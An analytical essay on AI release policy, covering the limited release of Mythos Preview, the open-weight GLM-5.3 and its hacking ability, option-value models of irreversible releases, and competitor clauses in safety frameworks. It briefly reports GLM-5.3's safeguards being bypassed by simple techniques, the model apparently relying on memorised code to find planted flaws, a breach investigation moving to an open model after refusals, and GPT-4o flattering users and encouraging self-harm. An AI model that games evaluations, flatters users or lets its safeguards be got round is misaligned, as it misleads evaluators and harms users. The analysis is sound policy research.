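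Defenders have a harder time in biology than in software. A software company can fix a flaw once and send the fix to every customer, but nobody can do that for human immunity. Britain authorized its first Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and vaccinating the population took many more months. A model might speed up vaccine design without doing much to speed up trials, manufacturing or injections. A researcher who finds a software flaw can also report it and have it removed, but one who finds a way to make a virus spread more easily has created a danger that may have no remedy.

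Some biological defenses, such as better ventilation and early outbreak detection, don't depend on knowing the threat in advance. A model could help with these, but mostly through hosted access and over years. A developer whose model does more good than harm in software therefore needs to weigh the benefits and harms in biology separately.

### The limited release of Mythos Preview

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic faced a choice much like Alder's. Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, could find serious software flaws and write exploits for them with little or no human help. On April 7 the company announced it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to eleven large organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software.

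Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced this program, argues that other developers would soon have models with similar abilities and that some might not release them safely. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It had already used its model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Developers had fixed both flaws by the time of the announcement.

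The program grew quickly. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organizations would join. Even with them, the program includes only a small share of the world's software developers. Few hospitals would qualify as makers of critical software, but hospitals would benefit from repairs to the products they buy.

### The arrival of GLM-5.3

On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. Selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments. The model's ability to exploit them was less intentional. Z.ai wrote in its model card that cyber capability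 developed "faster than we expected" as training continued. The weights came out on August 28, Patrick Cornelißen reported the next day on the German site KIberblick.

On September 17, the US government's CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3, finding it the most capable open-weight model yet in cybersecurity. Blanco reports that CAISI put the model about four months behind the American frontier.

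Anthropic published its own tests on September 29. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview had now reached malicious actors. Part of the evidence came from ExploitBench, the set of Chrome flaws on which AISI and CAISI had tested Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference small enough to be chance. On another set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

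In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. These figures measure how often the model agreed to help. Blanco notes that the simulation ran no code, so it couldn't show whether any attack would have worked.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells hosted access to its models, and a report that a much cheaper competitor is dangerous could help its business. Once the credits ran out, Anthropic planned to charge Project Glasswing's participants $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million received. Z.ai charged $1.40 and $4.40 for GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

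But others also found that the model was a large advance. The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated attacks that each required several dependent steps. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's (日本時事新聞, 2026, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*). Z.ai's own figures also show a large advance. Anthropic's interest is therefore a better reason to question its conclusions about policy than to question its measurements.

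### How many flaws the head start removed

GLM-5.3's weights were published 143 days, or nearly five months, after Project Glasswing was announced. That gap is within the range by which open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones in hacking. Some partners had started a few weeks before the announcement, so their head start was slightly longer.

Defenders found many flaws in that time. On May 22, Anthropic reported that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The company had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, for which it published figures on each stage from discovery to repair.

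| Serious flaws in open-source software, as of May 22 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

Maintainers had fixed 14% of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, some of which only the model had rated as serious. If the unchecked findings were as reliable as the checked ones, the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in the projects, and maintainers had fixed about 2% of them.

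The bottleneck had shifted from the model to the people who had to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity, write a report and design a fix. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average.

May 22 was early, though, because researchers conventionally give developers 90 days to fix a flaw before making it public. That period had ended by August 20 for every flaw Anthropic had reported by May 22, so maintainers had probably fixed many more by the time GLM-5.3's weights appeared on August 28. Anthropic was also preparing to report another 827 serious flaws. Fixing all of those and the original 530 would have removed about 35% of the expected 3,900. The true share on August 28 could have been lower or higher, and we would need a count from late August to know what the head start achieved.

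The count also leaves out repairs that companies made to their own products. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, calculated that only 97 of 1,596 open-source flaws of all severities had confirmed fixes, and that those 97 were less than 1% of all the flaws discovered. The 1% figure is misleading because Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. A company that finds a flaw in its own code can skip most of the reporting and start fixing it.

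In Alder's example, hospitals had to repair 26% of flaws for the release to be neutral. If they had repaired only 14%, criminals would still have found a usable flaw in about 45% of networks and caused 4.5 shutdowns a year. Anthropic's figures can't be used directly in that formula, because a fix that maintainers have written may not have reached users. But the figures show how far a count of discovered flaws can overstate the protection defenders have gained.

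Some of the repairs would have happened without Mythos Preview. In three weeks, companies fixed more than 2,100 vulnerabilities using Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could pay to use. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without advanced models. To estimate what the limited release contributed, an assessor would have to subtract the repairs that would have happened anyway, just as Alder subtracts the break-ins criminals could manage with older tools.

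### Whether defenders needed the weights

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as an answer to restricted access. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, it argued that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, not just a few companies with closed models. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws and said its models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, some about 40 years old.

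Someone who runs a model privately doesn't have to persuade a provider that an investigation is legitimate. Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, was investigating a breach that involved OpenAI's models when American models' safeguards stopped them from helping. It used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios. A hospital might also prefer to run a model privately so that it doesn't have to send details of its network to another company.

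Z.ai's count of vulnerabilities is weaker evidence. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) describes 1,097 of them as medium to high severity, while Axios describes more than 1,000 as high or critical, a difference that matters when deciding what to fix first. Automated searches also produce many false leads. According to noze, 759 crashes in the research paper behind CyberGym, a benchmark for finding flaws, led to only nine confirmed new vulnerabilities. Discovering a flaw also helps defenders only after somebody fixes it.

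The two-week delay was too short for much of that. At the average speed in Anthropic's data, maintainers who learned of a serious flaw on August 14 would have finished the fix on August 28, the day the weights came out. Their users would still have had to install it. Z.ai may have reported some flaws earlier, and it also used the delay to work on safeguards. Cornelißen thinks outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved.

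GLM-5.3's lead over other open-weight models was much larger in exploiting flaws than in finding them. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which people could already download, scored 80.0% on CyberGym in Z.ai's tests, and GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%. On ExploitBench, which also gives credit for partial progress, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. Attackers need a working exploit, while defenders mainly need to find and repair flaws, though an exploit can help them prove that a flaw is serious. By these scores, publishing GLM-5.3 probably helped attackers more than defenders.

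The gain in finding flaws may be even smaller than it looks. Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed code from memory, which contributed to the answer. A model that has memorized the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. This wouldn't help it find a real unknown flaw, because the memorized version would contain the flaw too.

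The hardware needed to run the model limits both attackers and defenders. Cornelißen lists the full model at 1,508 gigabytes and the most compressed version, which performs noticeably worse, at 217 gigabytes. He argues that the release helps attackers less than the headlines suggest, because anyone who can afford the equipment could have paid $20 for a hosted model. A hosted model does cost less, but the host can refuse a request or close an account. Many of the small teams that Z.ai wanted to help can't afford the hardware either, although they could use the model through a hosting company.

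Alder can work out how much more publication would have to help defenders to do better than vetted access. Suppose vetted access reaches only some defenders and cuts the success rate by 10% instead of 20%, again after six months. Hospitals would suffer 3.8 shutdowns in the first year. Publishing to everyone on January 1 would do better only if wider use by defenders cut the success rate by more than 48%. In later years, with the repairs already in place, it would need to cut the rate by just over 28%. Publication therefore makes more sense if many defenders can't get hosted access and the benefits last for years.

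Developers can also extend hosted access to more defenders. On October 6, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, with fewer blocked requests for those who qualify. Each defender who gets help this way reduces the added benefit of publishing the weights. However, independent researchers may find it hard to qualify, and every defender who uses hosted access depends on the company's permission.

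### What a month without known attacks can show

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, challenged the alarm about GLM-5.3 on October 6. According to Blanco's summary, Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had by every measure reached the level of ability that people associated with Mythos Preview. Anyone had been able to download it for more than a month, yet there was little public evidence that anything had changed. Lambert suggested that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights, there would have been more incidents, but the world would probably have been more or less fine. He thought this weakened the case for banning open models, but acknowledged that he had much to learn about cybersecurity and that the real answer would take years.

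This is a reasonable way to test a prediction of immediate disaster. It is much less informative about a moderate increase in harm. Only 39 days had passed since the weights came out. If serious attacks happen independently and at a steady rate, then:

**chance of no attacks = e^(−expected number of attacks)**

Alder expects its model to cause one extra shutdown a year, or about 0.11 in 39 days. Even if that estimate is right, there is a 90% chance of no extra shutdowns in that time, and Alder would have to wait three years for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the model caused 40 extra shutdowns a year, the chance of none in 39 days would be only 1.4%, so seeing none would be strong evidence against an effect that large.

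That last result assumes everyone would know which attacks involved the model. If investigators publicly linked only one in ten of those attacks to it, the chance of seeing none would rise from 1.4% to 65%. Attackers also need time to set up a model and choose targets, and victims may not notice an intrusion for months.

Lambert observed that most publicly documented attacks that used AI involved closed rather than open models. This may be partly because developers can monitor only the models they host. At least one known attack involved open-source tools before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Axios reported in August that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An assessor would count that attack in the baseline.

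Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* gives another reason the effect could be hard to see. He argues that most of the criminal economy isn't held back by any one task, and that privately run AI agents could help with many tasks at once. If he is right, the harm might appear mainly as more ordinary break-ins, with nothing to suggest that a new model was responsible.

Events soon made Lambert reconsider. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on October 30, described a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures the previous week that people were calling "Black October". One of the vulnerabilities affected GitLab, a service that stores software code. Lambert wrote that this was when the cyber risks of AI models began to materialize. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance had also paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars, though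 he cautioned that the industry had a long history of such thefts. He took the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working.

These events weaken the claim that nothing had changed, but they don't show that GLM-5.3 caused the change. A disclosure is a report of a flaw, and defenders who search with AI will report more flaws even if the number of attacks stays the same. Other strong models were also in use by then. To tell whether attackers or defenders were gaining more, investigators would need to know how often criminals exploited flaws before victims installed a fix, and whether this had become more common since August 28.

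## Allowing for releases that cannot be undone

Lambert changed his mind about the cyber risks of open models two months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. If Z.ai had changed its mind too, it could have stopped offering the model on its own servers, but it couldn't have taken back the copies people had downloaded. Anyone assessing a release therefore has to allow for evidence that will arrive too late to use.

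### What a developer can take back

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not have withdrawn in the same way. People were downloading it from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

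A developer can disable a hosted model for every user at once. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The department later relaxed the restriction, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

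Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 image generator created by the AI company Runway, shows that a model's weights can remain available after its developer tries to withdraw them. Researchers at Stanford later found hundreds of items of child sexual abuse material in its training data, and offenders were using such models to produce more. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that when the model disappeared from Hugging Face, people had downloaded it from the site more than six million times in one month. It was still available on Civitai, another hosting site, along with hundreds of models derived from it. After Runway took down the original page, one Hugging Face user uploaded an archival copy and another posted a mirror. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* described the model as still circulating widely.

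A ban can prompt people to make more copies of a model. When Civitai announced that it would remove models designed to depict real people, its users organized an effort to download them and upload them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Takedowns can still make a model much harder for casual users to find, but a developer can't count on them to end the harm.

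Developers also can't take back what people have learned from a model, even a hosted one. If a criminal has used Alder's hosted service to find 50 flaws in hospital software, Alder can close the account to keep the criminal from finding more, but the criminal will still know about those 50. A competitor that has recorded the model's answers can still train on them. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an economic analysis of dangerous technologies, assumes that people who have learned to build bombs will always know how. Hosted access is therefore only partly reversible, though much more reversible than publication.

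### What it is worth to keep the choice open

Economists worked on this problem long before AI. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) analyzes decisions to develop natural land when the development is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain. OECD's *Quasi-option value* credits the idea to them and to Claude Henry, who published related work the same year. It uses the example of a forest that could become farmland. The owner knows roughly what crops would earn but not what the forest is worth, because it may contain valuable genetic information that nobody has studied. An owner who waits can still clear the forest next year, but can't get the original back after clearing it. Option value is what the owner gains by keeping the choice open until more is known.

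Suppose a third invented company, Cedar, can publish a model's weights now or wait a year. The assessment covers two years and counts benefits and harms to everyone, in millions of dollars. While the model is available, it brings benefits of 10 a year. There is a 20% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it also causes harm of 40 a year. Cedar will learn whether the model is dangerous at the end of the first year, whether or not it has published.

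**release now = 2 × (10 − 0.2 × 40) = 4**

**wait, then release only if safe = 0.8 × 10 = 8**

Waiting has twice the expected value of publishing now. Cedar's users lose a year of benefits if the model is safe, but waiting prevents two years of harm if the model is dangerous. An assessor who compared publishing now only with never publishing would approve it, because its expected value is positive.

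The result depends on Cedar being unable to withdraw the model. Suppose Cedar could instead offer a hosted service with the same yearly benefits and risks, and shut it down completely if the model proved dangerous. The first year would be worth 2 and the second 8, for a total of 10. Cedar should then start immediately, even though the model is just as likely to be dangerous as before.

Economists use "option value" for two quantities, which Traeger (2014) distinguishes in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. One is the value of learning while waiting. If Cedar waited until the second year, its expected gain would be 8 if it learned in the meantime and 2 if it published having learned nothing, so learning adds 6. The other is the net advantage of waiting over acting now, which is 8 − 4, or 4. This net advantage can be negative, but the value of learning never is. Fisher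 and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, criticized another economist for confusing the two.

For example, suppose the chance of danger were 10% instead of 20%. Learning would still be worth 3, but publishing now would be worth 12 and waiting only 9. Cedar should publish at once if the chance of danger is below one in seven (about 14%). Arrow and Fisher had likewise argued that people should sometimes take irreversible actions. Irreversibility lowers the value of acting now, and the decision-maker then weighs benefits against drawbacks as usual.

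### Adding a competitor and defenders

Cedar's calculation assumes that nobody will have the model if Cedar discovers that it is dangerous. Suppose instead that another developer will publish an equal model at the start of the second year, whatever the evidence shows. If Cedar waits, the world gets no benefit or harm in the first year and the same gamble as before in the second:

**wait = 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2**

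Publishing now is still worth 4 because a second equal model changes nothing, so Cedar should publish. If Cedar waited, it would still learn whether the model was dangerous, but it could no longer use that knowledge to keep the model out of circulation.

Now suppose Cedar gives vetted defenders access during the wait, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, and their preparations halve the harm a dangerous model would cause. Waiting is then worth more than publishing, even though the competitor still publishes:

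**wait = 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6**

| What happens in the second year | Release now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else publishes an equal model | 4 | 8 |
| A competitor publishes an equal model | 4 | 2 |
| A competitor publishes, but defenders have used the wait to halve the harm | 4 | 6 |

The best choice changes twice in this table, although the model's benefits and its chance of being dangerous stay the same. Cedar therefore can't justify waiting just because a release is permanent, or releasing just because a competitor will publish. It also needs to know what it or anyone else could do with the extra year.

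Small changes in the estimates could also change whether waiting is better. If defenders make no preparations, waiting is better as long as the chance that the competitor publishes is below two in three. If the competitor is certain to publish, waiting is better only if defenders cut the harm by more than a quarter.

The last row also assumes that defenders could not achieve the same reduction if Cedar published now. If they could use the published weights to halve the harm by the second year, releasing now would be worth 2 in the first year and 6 in the second, for a total of 8, which would beat waiting. A developer that delays to help defenders should therefore check that they need the head start and couldn't do the same work equally well after publication.

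Defenders may also fail to finish in time. Commey calculates the chance that they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the model becomes public. If *d* is the defenders' rate of deployment and *a* is the attackers' rate of finding a substitute, both per year, then:

**chance of finishing in time = d ÷ (d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a) × years of waiting))**

In Commey's illustrative figures, defenders take about five months on average and attackers just over a year, which gives defenders about a 70% chance of succeeding in a one-year wait. If defenders took two years on average and attackers three months, the chance would be only 11%, and even an unlimited wait would barely raise it. If Cedar's defenders halve the harm only when they finish in time, waiting is worth 4.8 in the first case and about 2.4 in the second, so Cedar should wait in the first and publish in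 the second.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) also finds that the effect of a release depends on whether defenders are ahead. In its simulations, when attackers and defenders had the same model, moving both from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 but changed defenders' overall outcome very little. When defenders had a model one generation newer than the attackers' model, they could start building protection before attackers were ready. Like Commey's figures, these results depend on assumptions about how quickly each side can act.

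### When waiting teaches nothing

In the first row of the table, Cedar learns whether its model is dangerous just by waiting a year. Waiting alone rarely produces that evidence. If Cedar withholds the weights and nobody studies them, it will know no more next year than it does now. Waiting would then be worth 2, and Cedar would do better to publish immediately.

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish between information that people can get without developing a site and information that comes only from developing it. Biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants while the forest still stands. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to learn whether a site off the coast of California contains enough oil to be worth extracting. The case for doing some development now is stronger when only development provides the information.

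Cedar can retrain a private copy of its model to find out how well it attacks software, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss for biology and hacking. That test can't show how many criminals would bother to use the model, or what tools strangers would build around it. Delay brings no gain if nothing can resolve the uncertainty, so a developer that proposes to wait should say what it expects to find out, and how.

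Staged access can provide some of this information without committing the developer to publication, much like an exploratory well. OpenAI used a version of it with GPT-2. Suppose Cedar spends the first year running a hosted pilot that produces a tenth of the benefits and a tenth of the harm of a full release. If the pilot always reveals whether the model is dangerous, it is worth 0.2 in the first year and allows an informed choice worth 8 in the second. Even an unreliable pilot could be worthwhile:

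**value of a pilot = 2.2 + 6 × share of dangerous models it detects**

If no competitor is about to publish and the pilot raises no false alarms, the pilot is better than immediate publication as long as it would detect more than 30% of dangerous models. To detect that many, it has to resemble the eventual release closely enough. A pilot limited to vetted companies won't show how criminals would use the model, and a pilot with filters won't show what people would do without the filters.

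Casper and colleagues discuss ways to make the trial more realistic. One is for the developer to let customers fine-tune a hosted model before releasing its weights. They expect that the developer would usually not restrict the training data, so that it could see the kinds of misuse an open release might bring. The developer would learn more than it would from a filtered service and could still cut off access, but it would also be allowing some misuse.

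A developer could also give users part of the model and keep the rest on its own servers. This is slow, because the two parts have to exchange data constantly, and researchers don't yet know how easily attackers could reconstruct the missing part of a large model. Another option is to release an encrypted model that works only with the developer's cooperation. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than the 2.8 trillion in Moonshot's Kimi K3.

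*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies how a regulator should control a company that may know more than the regulator and gain more from the technology than society does. It proves that, in its mathematical model, the best guarantee against a bad outcome is a cap on how fast the company can scale up, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. Such a cap suits a hosted service, whose developer can admit more users each month. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of the scale in a single step, so the limit would have to apply to the stages before publication.

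### What withholding can make permanent

Some consequences of keeping a model closed are also hard to reverse. Pindyck (1998) makes the equivalent point about pollution in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, which is a reason to restrict emissions early. But a power company that installs equipment to meet a new rule can't recover the money if the rule turns out to be unnecessary, which is a reason to delay the rule. An analyst who counts only one of these effects will favor one side.

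For AI, one concern is concentrated power. A company or government that alone controls a capability for long enough may gain an advantage that later publication can't remove. Commey also mentions that attackers could compromise a provider, or that a failure at one service could affect everyone who relies on it. Just Security points out that most governments, universities and startups will never be able to build frontier models, and many can't afford to depend entirely on expensive closed ones.

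Keeping models closed can also prevent useful research. According to Casper and colleagues, DeepSeek's publication of R1 allowed independent researchers to study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Some defenses may never be built if independent maintainers lack access, because they know software, languages and local systems that a large company may overlook. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for keeping a mix of open and closed models, partly so that defensive tools can spread widely.

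These losses belong in Cedar's calculation. When no competitor is about to publish, waiting beats releasing by 4, so lasting losses from the delay would have to exceed 4, or 40% of a year's benefits, to change the decision. When a competitor will publish and defenders halve the harm, losses above 2 would change it.

Still, withholding is usually easier to reverse than publication. Cedar can upload the weights tomorrow if it decides it was too cautious. Researchers will have lost a year, but they can start work the next day. The argument from permanence is strongest when waiting could allow a specific harm that later access wouldn't repair, such as a rival becoming entrenched or an attack that open tools would have prevented. It is weaker when the only loss is delay, which the example already includes.

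Commey tested how much such assumptions matter by comparing release policies under 2,048 combinations of inputs. Permanently controlled access was the best policy in 25.8% of cases when the assumed lasting losses from closed systems were in the lowest quarter of their range, and in 12.7% when they were in the highest quarter. These percentages aren't probabilities, and they changed a lot when Commey used wider or narrower ranges. But they show that an assessor who assumes closed systems cause no lasting losses may favor control more than the evidence justifies.

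### Making published weights less dangerous

A developer could also try to limit the dangerous knowledge in the weights it releases. Models gain most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn from large amounts of text and other data. Removing that knowledge afterwards is difficult, so developers can filter dangerous material out of the data before pretraining begins.

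Filtering training data has had mixed results, according to a review by Casper and colleagues. Several teams substantially reduced models' knowledge of biological threats with it. One team's filter used less than 1% as much computing as training the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to last better when it removes a whole scientific field than when it targets a narrow topic or a general tendency such as abusive language. But Wallace and colleagues found that one such filter was ineffective for gpt-oss. Also, a model trained without information about biological threats can still answer questions about them if someone gives it a textbook or a scientific paper.

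Filtering could change a decision even if it only partly works. In the example without a competitor, Cedar should publish immediately if filtering reduces the chance of danger from 20% to below 14% without reducing the benefits. That reduction is modest, but Cedar would need good evidence of it.

Alder would find this harder than a developer worried about biology would, because the knowledge that helps criminals attack hospital software also helps defenders repair it. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks even though Moonshot said it had cut hacking data. This shows how much hacking ability can remain after such a cut. It doesn't prove that the measure failed, because the model might have done better without it.

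Other researchers are trying to make weights resist harmful retraining. They often report that their models withstood thousands or even tens of thousands of harmful training examples. But when others attacked these defenses, the best held out for only several hundred training steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights). Methods that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and fluent. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

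A weak defense can still discourage people with little skill or patience, at least until someone posts a copy without it. But it would hardly slow the criminal groups in Alder's example, which know how to adapt a model. Because the release is permanent, attackers can also keep looking for a way around the defense for years, and the developer can't repair the copies they hold. Alder therefore shouldn't lower its estimate of harm because of a defense that only its inventors have tested.

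### What law can do after publication

The United States has tried to control exports of model weights, but mostly before they are published. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that covered certain closed models but excluded models with published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a forum post about the rule, criticizes it for leaving most open development uncontrolled. According to Tech Policy Press, this gap exists for a practical reason, since nobody can contain a model's distribution once its weights are public. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

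Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published models, but "only at the right chokepoints". Computing power is one candidate, because people can't copy chips the way they copy files. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which rescinded the 2025 rule, also restricts exports of advanced chips to overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. If this makes it harder for those companies to train advanced models, as intended, it could lengthen the diffusion lag for the next dangerous capability. It would do little about a model that criminals have already downloaded, since running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

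Governments can also pressure companies that host or use published models. Lawfare describes a debate in Washington over making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations have warned against broad restrictions on open models. Such measures would affect law-abiding businesses most, because they need a public host and have a reputation to protect. Someone planning a crime can use a private copy, and the history of Stable Diffusion 1.5 suggests that copies would remain easy to find.

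License terms are weaker still. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's open-weight models even though the license prohibited it. A developer can sue only if it learns who broke the license and can reach them in court. Prosecutors can still charge anyone who attacks a hospital, whatever tool they used, but only after the harm has happened.

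That leaves controls that apply before the weights are released, which have their own problems. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse. According to the Harvard Law Review, it is still unsettled whether a hosted model's answer to a prompt from abroad counts as an export. American courts might also treat weights as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers this unclear but recommends that any licensing system include constitutional protections for speech anyway. Those protections take time to build, so a government that wants the power to stop a dangerous release has to establish it well before a developer is ready to publish.

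## Testing the argument that someone else would release it anyway

When Cedar expected a competitor to publish an equal model, waiting was worthwhile only if defenders used the time well. Some developers go further and argue that holding back a dangerous system achieves nothing if someone else will release a similar one. This is the replaceability argument.

The argument is strongest when the competitor's system is equally capable, easy to get and less well protected. Suppose Dogwood, another invented company, has published the weights of a model as good as Alder's. Hospitals then suffer five shutdowns a year, whatever Alder does. Alder offers its model only as a hosted service and spends $20 million a year on safeguards, but any criminal the safeguards stop can download Dogwood's model instead. The $20 million protects no hospital, and Alder could have spent it repairing hospital software.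 If the safeguards also drive customers to Dogwood, Alder loses revenue that might have paid for safety research.

If all of that is true, the argument succeeds, at least for a developer that cares only about the number of shutdowns. But developers rarely know that all of it is true. Some philosophers and courts also hold people responsible for harm that would have happened anyway.

### How companies use the argument

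In a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research nonprofit, Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks in October 2025. At least six compared the risk from their own models with that from competitors' models, explicitly or by implication.

| Company | Position in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards if a competitor developed or released a highly dangerous system without comparable ones |
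| Anthropic | Might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent measures |
| Google DeepMind | Could adjust its security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | Counted a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Considered what a model added to available tools, including open-weight models |
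| Amazon | Considered what a model added to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Williams and colleagues find this reasoning unusual. They can't imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The closest parallel they found is in virus research, where one more laboratory adds relatively little risk if several already work with the same virus. But regulators supervise those laboratories strictly.

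The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets conditions for adjusting OpenAI's safeguards in response to a competitor's system. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the system exists and lacks comparable safeguards, publicly announce that it is adjusting its own, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and share information to support that claim. The clause still drew criticism, Fortune (2025) reported.

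OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, partly because its unreleased Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that rating, the first of its kind, in *Path to Astra*, still using the Preparedness Framework. The competitor clause covers Critical systems too, so the rewrite could affect the safeguards on OpenAI's most dangerous models. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI also has a baseline that doesn't change with competitors' releases. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, measures the help a model gives to novices against the tools available in 2021.

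Anthropic has changed its position the most. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company's first policy, in 2023, included a promise to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. That policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Anthropic widened that exception in October 2024, but until February 2026 it was still committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever others did.

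The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that approach. It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't commit Anthropic to following the industry-wide recommendations if others don't. Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, though it acknowledges that this situation hasn't yet arisen. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

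*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by the person who led the rewrite, says the change was smaller than it looked. It points out that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. It also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

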